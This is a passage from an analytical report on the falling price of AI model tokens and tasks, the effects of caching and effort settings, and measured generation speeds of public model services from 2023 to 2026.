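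Zhu also tried to calculate a price index per completed task. The results were too uncertain to show even whether the price had risen or fallen, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. They covered only 14 of the 87 models on the Epoch AI report's cost frontier, too few to test the report's 13-fold estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

Put in the same units, the main results look like this:

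| Quantity | Unit | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at various scores, six benchmarks | token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Cheapest model at GPT-3's MMLU level | token | 2021–2024 | 10-fold |
| Cheapest route to a score, five benchmarks | question | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Price-performance leaders, three benchmarks | full test | 2024–2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Cheapest model above the 75th percentile | token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 2.3-fold |
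| Average price, adjusted for quality | token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Average price of the same products | token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

The largest gap in the estimates is between studies that follow the cheapest model and those that average over the market. An OECD index is in the second group. Zhu reports that it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year, although it also covers models for images and other media.

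Within the first group, the age of the performance level seems to matter most. Epoch AI's first study began each series on the day a leading model came out, when the price was highest. A study that starts with a level several models already offer will find a slower fall in price.

Benchmark contamination could make any of these estimates too high. Test questions leak into training data, and a model trained on the answers scores above its real ability. This is more likely for newer models, because the questions have had longer to leak. A small, cheap model may then appear to match an old, expensive one because it has partly memorised the test. Appenzeller gave this warning about MMLU in 2024, and Zhu's data allow a rough check. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on Zhu's scale. On six of the nine that Zhu could test, scores differed between models from different years in ways that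 their overall ability would not predict. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between generations.

Leaving out those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the fall in the hedonic index. Across Zhu's three treatments of measurement error, the index fell by 40% to 59% a year with all ten benchmarks and by 29% to 32% without the six suspect ones. The index depends less on the ranking than on the distances between models, because it multiplies the gain in capability by the price buyers pay for each unit of capability. Leaving out the suspect benchmarks reduced that price by up to half. Nobody has published a similar test for the cheapest-model studies, which usually rely on one benchmark at a time and so have less protection against a leaked one.

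Changing profit margins affect every row because all the studies use list prices, which can differ from what buyers pay and may be below cost. The price cuts of September 2026 show how hard it is to separate margins from technology. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna and the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol at half the price of their predecessors or less. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company credited better inference and caching. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cut prices, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 about an hour earlier and xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before at less than half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

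Even the size of the cut depends on which GPT-5.6 price is the baseline. Willison notes that the GPT-5.6 prices were promotional and that OpenAI had scheduled a 25% increase for November. With a 3:1 blend, GPT-6 Luna costs 20 cents per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna costs 2.25 times as much at its promotional price of 45 cents, and would have cost 2.8 times as much at the planned November price of 56 cents.

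## What buyers pay, per token and per task

A company can pay far less than its supplier's list prices because of cached input, batch service and negotiated discounts. Zhu notes that if discounts grew between early 2025 and mid-2026, the prices buyers paid fell faster than list prices. Purchase records capture these discounts, but the average price calculated from them also changes when buyers switch models or use models differently.

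### Effective prices and token indexes

The most widely quoted records come from Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for other firms. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* uses card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses, which show how much a firm spends on AI but not how many tokens it gets. Ramp also has a tool that connects to firms' accounts with AI providers and records both tokens and dollars. According to *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (Bacudo, 2026), Ramp developed the tool with more than 1,300 businesses that together handle over 100 trillion tokens a month. Dividing the dollars by the tokens gives an effective price that covers every kind of token and reflects every discount.

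Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the effective price at 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the price had fallen further by October. It also reported an index from the data company Silicon Data.

| Index | Coverage | Peak in 2026 | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
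| Ramp, as of September | Ramp's customers | $1.15 (March) | $0.68 | 41% |
| Ramp, as of October | Ramp's customers, OpenAI and Anthropic only | $1.22 (late February) | about $0.63 | 48% |
| Silicon Data, October | over 400 models from many providers | $2.07 (late May) | about $0.95 | 54% |

The two Ramp peaks differ, perhaps because Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* also gives an average of 72 cents for April, but this figure must come from a different sample or use different weights, so joining it to the index would give a false trend. It would put nearly the whole fall between March and September in a single month, yet Ramp's figures in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) imply that on 1 August OpenAI's customers were still paying about 77 cents and Anthropic's about $1.15.

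Ramp's customers are also unusual. SemiAnalysis describes them as much keener on technology than typical firms. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. An average over tokens mostly reflects the habits of a few heavy users, many of them software companies.

Phillips and Salas describe the weighting of the Silicon Data index differently. Phillips calls it volume-weighted, which would make it total spending divided by total tokens. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, a post on an investment professionals' forum, calls it expenditure-weighted, which would give expensive models more influence. For example, if buyers use 90 million tokens at $1 per million and 10 million at $10 per million, the volume-weighted price is $1.90 per million and the expenditure-weighted price is $5.74.

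*Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) mistook the same index for a measure of total spending and reported that it had roughly doubled since late 2025. Because the index measures price, the doubling means that the average token became about twice as expensive in about half a year. The later fall of 54% brought the price back to roughly where it started. Over the same period, the price of a fixed level of performance was falling fast, so buyers must have been moving to better models. Ramp's records show such a move, with premium models' share of spending rising from 5.7% in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026.

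### Cached tokens and cheaper models

Agents lower the average price per input token by sending the same text many times, because repeated text can be cached and billed at a lower rate. Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps, each of which adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. The final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the provider bills 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's rates, the 100,000 new tokens cost 80 cents and the 950,000 cached ones cost 19 cents. The average is 94 cents per million tokens, which is 88% below the $8 rate for sending the same 100,000 tokens once, although the total bill is 24% higher.

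In April 2026, businesses paid an average of 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with the $3 list price Ramp gives. Ramp attributes the difference to caching. Cached input typically costs 90% less, according to the data vendor YipitData. At that discount, about 88% of all tokens would have to be cached input to bring the average down to 62 cents, even with no output. Output costs several times as much as input, so the true share would have to be higher unless volume discounts explain part of the difference.

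The effective price of a model is therefore a poor guide to its quality or its list price. In the same data, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cost $2.31 per million tokens, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 cost $1.42. Perhaps firms still use GPT-4o mainly in older software that reuses little text.

Buyers also switch to cheaper models. Ramp reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, as some firms made mid-priced models the default for their staff. That shift alone would lower the average price per token by an estimated 3% to 7%, depending on how much more frontier tokens cost than others. The lower estimate uses Ramp's April figures, when premium models accounted for 45.8% of tokens and 55.9% of cost, so a premium token cost about 1.5 times as much as other tokens on average. The higher estimate uses a ratio of about 2.6, inferred from frontier models'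 67.7% share of spending in September.

The actual fall was much larger. Between 1 August and 9 September, the effective price fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic, according to Roytburg. Both companies cut list prices in those weeks, including an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, which suggests that list-price cuts caused most of the fall. Some of the rest may come from more caching, or from switches between models that Ramp puts in the same class.

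Silicon Data's head of research told Phillips that customers were moving to open models, while Ramp found that only 3.6% of the businesses on its platform used them. Both could be right about their own samples. A firm that replaces Claude with an open model drops out of an index of OpenAI and Anthropic purchases, so the switch can't lower that index directly.

The average price per token can fall for reasons that have little in common technically. Caching saves computation. A list-price cut may come from cheaper serving or from a thinner margin, and a switch to a smaller model lowers the average without any technical progress. A firm that pays double for a fast mode raises the average. An outsider who sees only spending and token counts can't separate these changes or tell how fast the tokens arrived.

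### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

From January 2025 to April 2026, token use by businesses connected to Ramp's tool grew 11-fold and their spending grew sixfold, so the average price per token fell by about 46%. Growth in use far outweighed the price drop in that period, but more recently the two have nearly offset each other. Kharazian reported in November 2026 that prices had fallen 21% in a month, while spending rose 1.65% in October. If both figures cover the same month, token use grew by about 29%.

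More use can mean more tasks or more tokens per task. Suppose a task takes 20,000 tokens at $5 per million, which costs 10 cents. A year later the price has fallen to $1 per million, but the model reasons at length and reads more files, so the same task takes 200,000 tokens and costs 20 cents.

Failed attempts add to this. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives the formula

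cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

If attempts succeed independently with probability s, and the user can tell when one has failed, the expected number of attempts per success is 1/s. At a success rate of 50%, the 20-cent task costs 40 cents per success. With a model that costs 30% more per attempt but succeeds 80% of the time, it would cost about 33 cents per success.

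The multiples in this example are small compared with the change from chat to agents. The journalist Derek Thompson, citing SemiAnalysis data, writes that a typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before it produces an answer. At Ramp's September price of 68 cents per million, those tokens cost about 6.5 cents. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reports that businesses paid about $10 per million in early 2024, so a short chat of 1,000 tokens cost one cent. The price per token has fallen to about a fifteenth of what it was, but the agent job costs six or seven times as much as the chat did, though the two are different tasks.

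The cost of a given task can fall sharply within months. CatalystNeuro, a scientific software consultancy, wanted a model to read about 10,000 research papers and determine whether each had reused certain datasets. In August 2026, processing all the papers cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper, using a model as capable as the best of that spring. At March prices, the same work would have cost several thousand dollars.

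Not all of the extra use is valuable. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Uber spent its annual budget for Anthropic's coding agent in four months, and an executive said the company saw no clear link between token use and more useful features for customers. Token counts in purchase records overstate the useful work done if much of the use is like this.

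### Ord and Denain on the cost of new abilities

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the essays gathered in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that recent progress depends on rising use per task, because most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more computation each time a model runs. He also argues that the cost of agents' tasks may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

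In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so buyers have to pay for that reasoning to get the benefit.

Ord's main numbers come from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. It plots accuracy on competition mathematics against computation spent on reinforcement learning and, separately, on answering. Roughly a hundred times more computation on answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore gave about half the benefit of a tenfold increase in answering, and matching the full gain from 20% to 80% would take 100² = 10,000 times more training. A developer pays for training once, however many people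 use the model, but inference adds a cost to every task. If training gives such poor returns, further progress will depend on inference, and that cost will persist.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first, but doubts that they stay expensive. The dollar cost of a given level of ability has been falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In Denain's example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. At a 10-fold annual decline, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Distillation and better serving software make each token cheaper, and developers can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Ord's cost estimates for agents used only models that were the best available when they came out, so the estimates could not show how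 the cost of a given ability falls over time.

Denain also thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on thin evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computation axes, and the slopes depend on a handful of points. Training methods also differ widely. In one study of much smaller training runs, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one. Ord checked the estimate against results for o3 and GPT-5 and found them broadly consistent, which gives it some support, although all of those models came from one company.

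Denain acknowledges a weakness in this reply, which is that distilled models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Benchmark data may therefore exaggerate how fast the cost of real work falls. There may also be a size below which no model can handle long, varied tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection to Ord. A model that takes on bigger tasks will use more tokens, just as a person would need more hours. AI moves closer to being uneconomical only if its cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. If an agent spends $2 on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $20 on a job that a person would do for $1,000, the cost has grown tenfold but is still 2% of the human price.

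This objection seems right, but it does not help a finance department whose staff now give models the larger jobs. Ord describes what each new ability costs when it first appears, and Denain describes what the same ability costs later, so both can be right. The models a buyer picks determine which cost it faces. Ramp's customers moved towards premium models until the spring of 2026 and partly away from them in late summer.

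### Do investors pay for the price cuts?

A common objection to these figures is that AI companies sell below cost and investors cover the difference, so prices will rise when the money runs out. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, makes a version of this argument. GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and Phillips concludes that the industry is increasingly operating at a loss.

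Rising chip rents and falling token prices alone can't establish that providers' margins have shrunk. A provider whose rents rose by a quarter while token prices halved would keep the same margin if each chip handled 2.5 times as many tokens per hour. Software updates alone have produced gains nearly that large on some models. Cached tokens also count in full in a price index but need very little computation, so a shift towards them lowers both the average price and the average cost.

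Company losses are also ambiguous because a developer can lose money overall while charging more than it spends on serving. Suppose it earns $100 from customers and spends $60 on running models for them and $70 on training new ones. It loses $30 overall, but its margin on serving is 40%. The investors covering that loss are paying for future models rather than subsidizing today's tokens. Judging whether prices cover serving costs requires the margin on serving alone, excluding training, research and free users, and neither token index includes it.

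The evidence of subsidy is better for subscriptions. Axios reports that when GitHub, the code-hosting company, moved its Copilot assistant from flat fees to charges based on use, it described the change as part of building a "sustainable" business, and heavy users were shocked by their bills. This suggests the flat fee had not covered the cost of their use, but it is weak evidence about customers who already paid by the token.

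Subsidy is probably not the main cause of the long-run fall in prices. If serving costs had stayed constant while prices fell 13-fold a year, a company that broke even at the start would recover 8% of its costs after one year and 0.6% after two. Independent hosts of open models could hardly survive such losses, and they have no future model of their own to promote. Erdil estimated that such a host charged more in 2024 than it paid to rent its chips.

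A price fall over a few months could come entirely from lower margins. A provider that spent about 58 cents to serve a million tokens, half of Ramp's March price, could have cut its price to September's 68 cents with no technical improvement and still made a profit on each token. Phillips describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a price war, so lower margins are a plausible explanation for the 41% fall.

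## Measured speed of public services

The strongest public models generated about 8 tokens per second in April 2023 and between 55 and 97 in October 2026. Most of that gain came by the end of 2024, and measurement methods have changed too often to allow a reliable estimate of the annual rate. Tokens per second also does not measure how long a model takes to finish. In the October data, a model generating 234 tokens per second took five minutes longer to complete a short answer than one generating 58.

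### Speeds in 2023

Steinhardt wanted to compare the speed of language models with that of human thought, and Lev McKinney ran the tests in early April 2023. In each request, McKinney asked a model to count upwards from 1 and cut off its output after a set number of tokens, from 100 to 1,900. Fitting a straight line to the times separated the initial wait from the time per token.

GPT-4 generated 493 tokens per minute, or about 370 words. GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model behind the free version of ChatGPT, generated 1,641 tokens per minute, or about 1,200 words. Steinhardt estimated that humans think at 380 words per minute, nearly the same speed as GPT-4.

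McKinney also ran the Pythia family of open models on a single A100 chip. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, generated 30 tokens per second, and the smallest, with 70 million, generated 530. Making a model k times larger slowed it by a factor of about k^0.6, which is close to Erdil's square-root rule, although Erdil derived it for models spread over many chips.

Counting is an odd speed test by today's standards because the text is so predictable. A draft model would guess nearly every number correctly, so a service that uses speculative decoding could look much faster at counting than at writing an essay. Artificial Analysis says it uses varied prompts because speed depends on the type of text in this way.

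The researcher Fabien Roger kept a public tracker of the speed of OpenAI's models. By June 2023 it showed GPT-4 generating about 12 tokens per second, or 540 words per minute. The speed had risen by nearly half in about two months, although the model's name stayed the same.

### Slowdowns after release

Later readings from Roger's tracker showed speeds falling instead. GPT-4-1106-preview, the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, slowed from about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after its release in November 2023 to about 1,200 some time later. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 fell from about 6,000 to 3,000.

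Users of OpenAI's developer forum have reported similar changes. In *Is gpt4 turbo preview now slower than gpt 4?*, a user recalled that the new model was at first two to three times faster than GPT-4, but found that it now took 16 seconds where GPT-4 took 8. In *Inference speed of different models*, GPT-4.1 averaged about 40 tokens per second, ranging from 25 to 55. Another user in that thread concluded from launch-day tests that the service had slowed.

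GPT-4o may have slowed too. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, gives 100 to 150 tokens per second for the November 2024 version, measured within weeks of its release. In *Is gpt-4o-2024-11-20 recently just became slower?*, a forum user reports getting 65 tokens per second from the same version after GPT-5 was released.

Increased load is the most likely cause of the slowdown. A new model has few users, so it can run in small batches, and the batches grow as customers arrive. In the earlier H100 example, going from 32 requests per batch to 303 slowed each user's output by about the same proportion as GPT-4-1106-preview slowed. OpenAI may also have moved chips to newer models, as one forum user guessed. The forum evidence is weak by itself, since the tests often consist of about ten requests and people tend to start such threads when a service feels slow,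 a bias that Roger's tracker doesn't have.

Load also varies within a day. A reply in *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation* cites OpenAI help pages that mention slowness at peak hours. The reply adds that long conversations and an overloaded browser can make the ChatGPT website look slow, which is a reason to prefer tests that call the model directly.

Speed can also vary between versions of a model with the same name. The user who tested GPT-4o sent ten requests to each of three dated versions. The May 2024 version ran at 82 tokens per second, the August version at 40 and the November version at 65. Someone who tracked "GPT-4o" through these versions would have seen its speed halve and then partly recover, without knowing whether the model, the chips or the number of users had changed.

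### How Artificial Analysis measures speed

The fullest public record of speed comes from Artificial Analysis. It sends every service single requests with about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, and since November 2026 it has also run multi-step agent sessions. The tests run every six hours from a Google data centre in the central United States, with several requests in progress at once. For each kind of work, the company takes the median of each run and averages those medians over five days. The headline speed is the simple average of these results across the kinds of work.

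The figure for a model normally comes from its developer's own service. This makes sense for closed models, but an open model can have many hosts, and their speeds may be very different from the developer's. Time to first token is measured from when the request leaves the test machine, so it includes network delay and favours hosts near the centre of the country.

Providers have a motive to give a benchmark's requests special treatment. Artificial Analysis forbids providers to detect its traffic or to serve it in smaller batches than ordinary traffic, and it compares its results with those from separate accounts that look like any other developer's.

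Artificial Analysis has changed its method several times. Its *API & Data Access Services* previously offered results for prompts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, sent singly or ten at a time, as 14-day rolling averages. On 2 March 2026 the company switched its default speed from 1,000-token to 10,000-token prompts and introduced new test texts. On 3 November it replaced the 72-hour median for 10,000-token prompts with the five-day average across all kinds of work, and began calculating speed over the full duration of each request. The headline method therefore stayed the same for at most eight months in 2026.

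The forum tests of GPT-4o show how much the definition of speed can affect the result. The May 2024 version generated 82 tokens per second once it had started, but 68 counting the initial 1.3-second wait. The slower August version dropped only from 40 to 37, because a similar wait is a smaller share of the total time when a response takes longer.

GPT-6 Astra shows the break in the company's figures. On 30 October 2026, under the old definition, the model ran at 58 tokens per second at low reasoning effort and 79 at maximum effort. On 23 November, under the new definition, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gave 49 and 45. Because the definition changed, the 43% drop at maximum effort does not show that the model slowed by that much. Some of the drop could be real, but the five effort levels now differ by only 4 tokens per second instead of 21, which suggests that much of the earlier spread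 came from the method of measurement.

Readings varied even under the old method. An earlier Artificial Analysis page listed GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second at maximum effort, compared with 79 on 30 October. If two flagship models differed by that much, one would look clearly faster.

### Speeds in late 2026

The last broad snapshot under the old definition is Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* of 30 October 2026. The score in the table combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and agent work. Brackets show the effort level, which controls how long the model reasons.

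| Model | Score | Tokens per second | Seconds to first token | Seconds to a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest closed models** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 83 | 104 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 97 | 644 | 649 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 79 | 237 | 244 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 51 | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 50 | 63 | 71 | 79 |
| **Strongest open models** | | | | |
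| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 32 | 176 | 1 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 32 | 78 | 2 | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 53 | 3 | 50 |
| **Small closed models** | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 234 | 327 | 329 |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | 122 | 87 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 | 439 | 7 | 8 |

The strongest closed models run at fairly similar speeds, and the open ones are not consistently faster or slower. At the top of the speed ranking, Celeris-1 reached 1,663 tokens per second and K2 Horizon 375B reached 681, but K2 Horizon scored only 18 and Celeris-1 had no score. By 5 December, newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

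The two right-hand columns are hard to compare between closed and open models. Gemini, Claude and GPT models don't show their reasoning in these tests, so the first token a user receives is part of the answer. DeepSeek and GLM stream their reasoning, so the timing ends at the first reasoning token.

The last column is supposed to correct for this, but it appears to use a standard allowance for models that show their reasoning. Multiplying the speed of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the time between its first token and the end of the answer gives about 2,500 tokens, or 2,000 of reasoning plus the 500 of the answer. The same calculation gives about 2,500 for GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and Qwen3.8 27B at both its lowest and its highest effort, though measured counts for those two effort levels would be unlikely to match. These open models probably take longer than the table suggests when they reason at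 full effort. Since 3 November the company has timed each request directly.

### A series from 2023 to 2026

No single source covers the whole period, so the longest series combines several sources. The table lists the strongest models at each date separately from small or cheap ones.

| Date | Strongest models, tokens per second | Small or cheap models, tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
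| April 2023 | GPT-4: 8 | GPT-3.5-turbo: 27 | Steinhardt |
| June 2023 | GPT-4: 12 | – | Roger |
| November 2023, at release | GPT-4-1106-preview: 50 | GPT-3.5-turbo-1106: 100 | Roger |
| Some time later | GPT-4-1106-preview: 20 | GPT-3.5-turbo-1106: 50 | Roger |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 60; GPT-4o: 100–150 | – | Erdil |
| 30 October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 55–65; GPT-6 Astra: 58–79; Gemini 4 Carbon: 83; Claude Opus 5.5: 79–97 | GPT-6 Luna: 113–122; Claude Haiku 5.5: 161–234; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 439 | Artificial Analysis |

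These figures do not support a trend line, because the growth rate depends heavily on the starting model. OpenAI's leading model became 7 to 10 times faster between GPT-4 in April 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, or a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Measured from GPT-4-1106-preview at its release in November 2023, the gain is between 5% and 17% a year. Measured from GPT-4o in December 2024, speed fell. Anthropic's leading models ran at about 60 tokens per second in 2024 and between 55 and 97 in late 2026, which does not establish a trend either.

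The series does show a large jump in speed between early 2023 and the end of 2024, followed by nearly two years with no clear change. Erdil attributes the jump to a fall in model size, from about 1.8 trillion parameters in GPT-4 to perhaps 200 billion in GPT-4o, as companies trained smaller models on more text and distilled large models into small ones. The argument is partly circular, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and Erdil inferred it from the model's speed and price. But open models have changed in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B did better than the original GPT-4 on benchmarks, with a small fraction of its parameters.

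In the same article, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. If that happened, larger models may have offset the speed gains from better chips and software. Providers could also have used those improvements to lower costs instead of increasing speed. Companies keep the sizes and batch settings of the leading closed models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

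The evidence for a rising trend is somewhat stronger for small models, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is 16 times as fast as GPT-3.5-turbo was in April 2023. But OpenAI's cheap model of late 2026, GPT-6 Luna, is barely faster than GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 was at its release. "Small" also has no fixed meaning, so a company can make the fastest model in the category faster just by making it smaller.

### Paying for speed

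Buyers can often pay for faster service. Anthropic's fast mode serves the same model with a different setup. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second and its fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed, which would be about 130 tokens per second. Fast mode costs double the standard price for Claude Fable 5.2, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These offers let buyers pay for shorter waits. Suppose Fable 5.2 normally runs at 60 tokens per second, close to the 62 that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives for its predecessor, and that fast mode reaches the full 2.5 times that speed, or 150 tokens per second. A 10,000-token response then takes 67 seconds instead of 167. The output costs 80 cents instead of 40, so the buyer pays an extra 40 cents to save 100 seconds, or about $14 per hour saved.

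Each hour saved costs more when requests have long inputs, because fast mode also doubles the input price but speeds up only the output. For a request with 100,000 input tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens, fast mode adds about 18 cents and saves 20 seconds, or $32 per hour saved. Fast mode is probably worth either price to a programmer waiting for the output, but not to a company running jobs overnight.

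In Erdil's model, a buyer gains from this offer if α, the exponent that sets the value of speed, is above 0.76, since 2.5^0.76 is 2. This is only a threshold, because we can't tell from a price list how many customers accept the offer, and those who do might have paid much more.

The low premium is also a little surprising given the cost of serving. At the average slope of the InferenceX example, going 2.5 times as fast would cost about 3.7 times as much per token, but the premium only doubles the price. Cost may rise less steeply with speed in the range where Anthropic operates, or the standard price may include enough margin to cover part of the extra cost.

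OpenAI has also offered faster inference. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller, less capable version of GPT-5.3-Codex that runs on Cerebras chips and generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI launched it as a preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers with no public price per token, so its price multiple at launch can't be compared with Anthropic's.

Customers can also pay more for slower but better answers. In Artificial Analysis' October data, raising Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to maximum effort increased its score from 48 to 58, but it also increased the wait for the first token from 13 seconds to almost 11 minutes and the cost per task from $2.45 to $10.04.

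### From token speed to a finished answer

For a task that needs a single response, the waiting time is roughly

time to finish = initial delay + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second

A model that generates tokens faster can still take longer to finish if it needs more of them. Suppose one model generates 50 tokens per second and needs 3,000 tokens, including its reasoning. It finishes in 60 seconds. Another generates 100 tokens per second but needs 9,000 tokens, so it takes 90 seconds.

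Real gaps can be much larger. In the October table, Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort generated tokens four times as fast as GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, but took 329 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, compared with 12 seconds for Astra. Astra also scored higher. Haiku took only 11 seconds at low effort, so most of the delay came from the effort setting.

The November data for GPT-6 Astra separate the two effects even more cleanly, because token speed hardly changes between rows.

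| Effort | Score | Tokens per second | Seconds to first answer token | Minutes per task | Output tokens in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 48 | 37 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 47 | 97 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 45 | 200 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

Raising the effort setting from low to max increases the time per task sixfold, mostly because the model generates five times as much output. Going from xhigh to max raises the score by two points and doubles the time. At 45 tokens per second, the model generates about 9,000 tokens in 200 seconds, or 6,750 words of reasoning that the user never sees.

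A newer model can finish a task sooner without generating tokens any faster. OpenAI reports simulated times for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra's time was about 47% shorter, an improvement that a chart of tokens per second might not show.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also distort speed comparisons. In Willison's example, the same prompt took 63% more tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-6 Astra. If that ratio held for output, Sol would have to generate 63% more tokens per second to produce text at the same speed. Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis counted every model's output with a single OpenAI tokenizer, so its speeds compared how much text each model produced. It now uses each provider's own token count,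 which matches the count used for billing but makes models with shorter tokens look faster.

Long prompts add to the initial delay. Epoch AI measured this delay by switching off reasoning and asking for a one-word answer, with prompts of different lengths in random order. For GPT-6 Sol, Epoch AI estimates a wait of 1.3 seconds at about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds at about 850,000. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was slower at the shorter length (2.3 seconds) but faster at the longer one (15.1 seconds). The delay also varied between repeated requests of the same length, especially for Claude Opus 5, and Epoch AI suspects that queueing and routing between machines caused much of this variation.

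Agents also spend time waiting for their tools. A coding agent may write for 10 minutes and spend another 10 waiting for programs and tests to run. Doubling the token speed then cuts the job from 20 minutes to 15, so the agent can finish a third more jobs per hour. Artificial Analysis leaves tool time out of both its output speed and its time per task, so its 19.2 minutes for GPT-6 Astra covers only the writing.

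## Experiments on splitting one task into parallel work

A single answer gains little from a provider's spare capacity. In the earlier example of two H100 chips serving 64 users, a 10,000-token answer takes 128 seconds. If all of the chips' output could go into that one answer, it would take 2 seconds. Researchers have tried to get some of this speedup by running many attempts at once, letting a model split its reasoning into branches, and dividing jobs among teams of agents. Average speedups were mostly below threefold, and some teams of agents were slower than a single agent.

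### Why one answer is hard to divide

Some tasks can be split into fully independent parts. For example, 10,000 copies of a model could each read one of CatalystNeuro's 10,000 research papers, and the job would take only as long as the slowest paper. A non-agentic task, which a model answers in one continuous stretch of generation without tools or helpers, usually can't be split this way.

The basic obstacle to splitting one task is that a model writes an answer's tokens in order. Separate requests are much easier to handle in parallel, as the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes. Splitting each forward pass across chips and drafting tokens ahead both speed up generation, but later tokens still depend on earlier ones. For example, a copy of the model that starts on the second half of a proof has to work without the first half's results.

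Some prompts clearly divide into independent parts, such as a request for ten short stories. In *PARALLELPROMPT*, Kolawole, Santhanam and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in 358,000 prompts from public chat logs and confirmed them in 10.3%. Their checks rejected 38.6% of the candidate prompts, so even if every rejection was a mistake, the share would be only about 17%.

Kolawole and colleagues then ran the parts of some of these prompts in parallel on GPT-4 Turbo. Reading-comprehension prompts took 3.5 seconds instead of 10.3, and keyword extraction took 2.4 instead of 3.2. Prompts asking for several similar items took 3.8 seconds instead of 9.5, or 4.9 including the time another model took to find the parts, and the quality of those answers fell noticeably. They also report a 5.7-fold speedup for reading comprehension, but that figure compares time per unit of text, and the parallel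 version wrote about twice as much.

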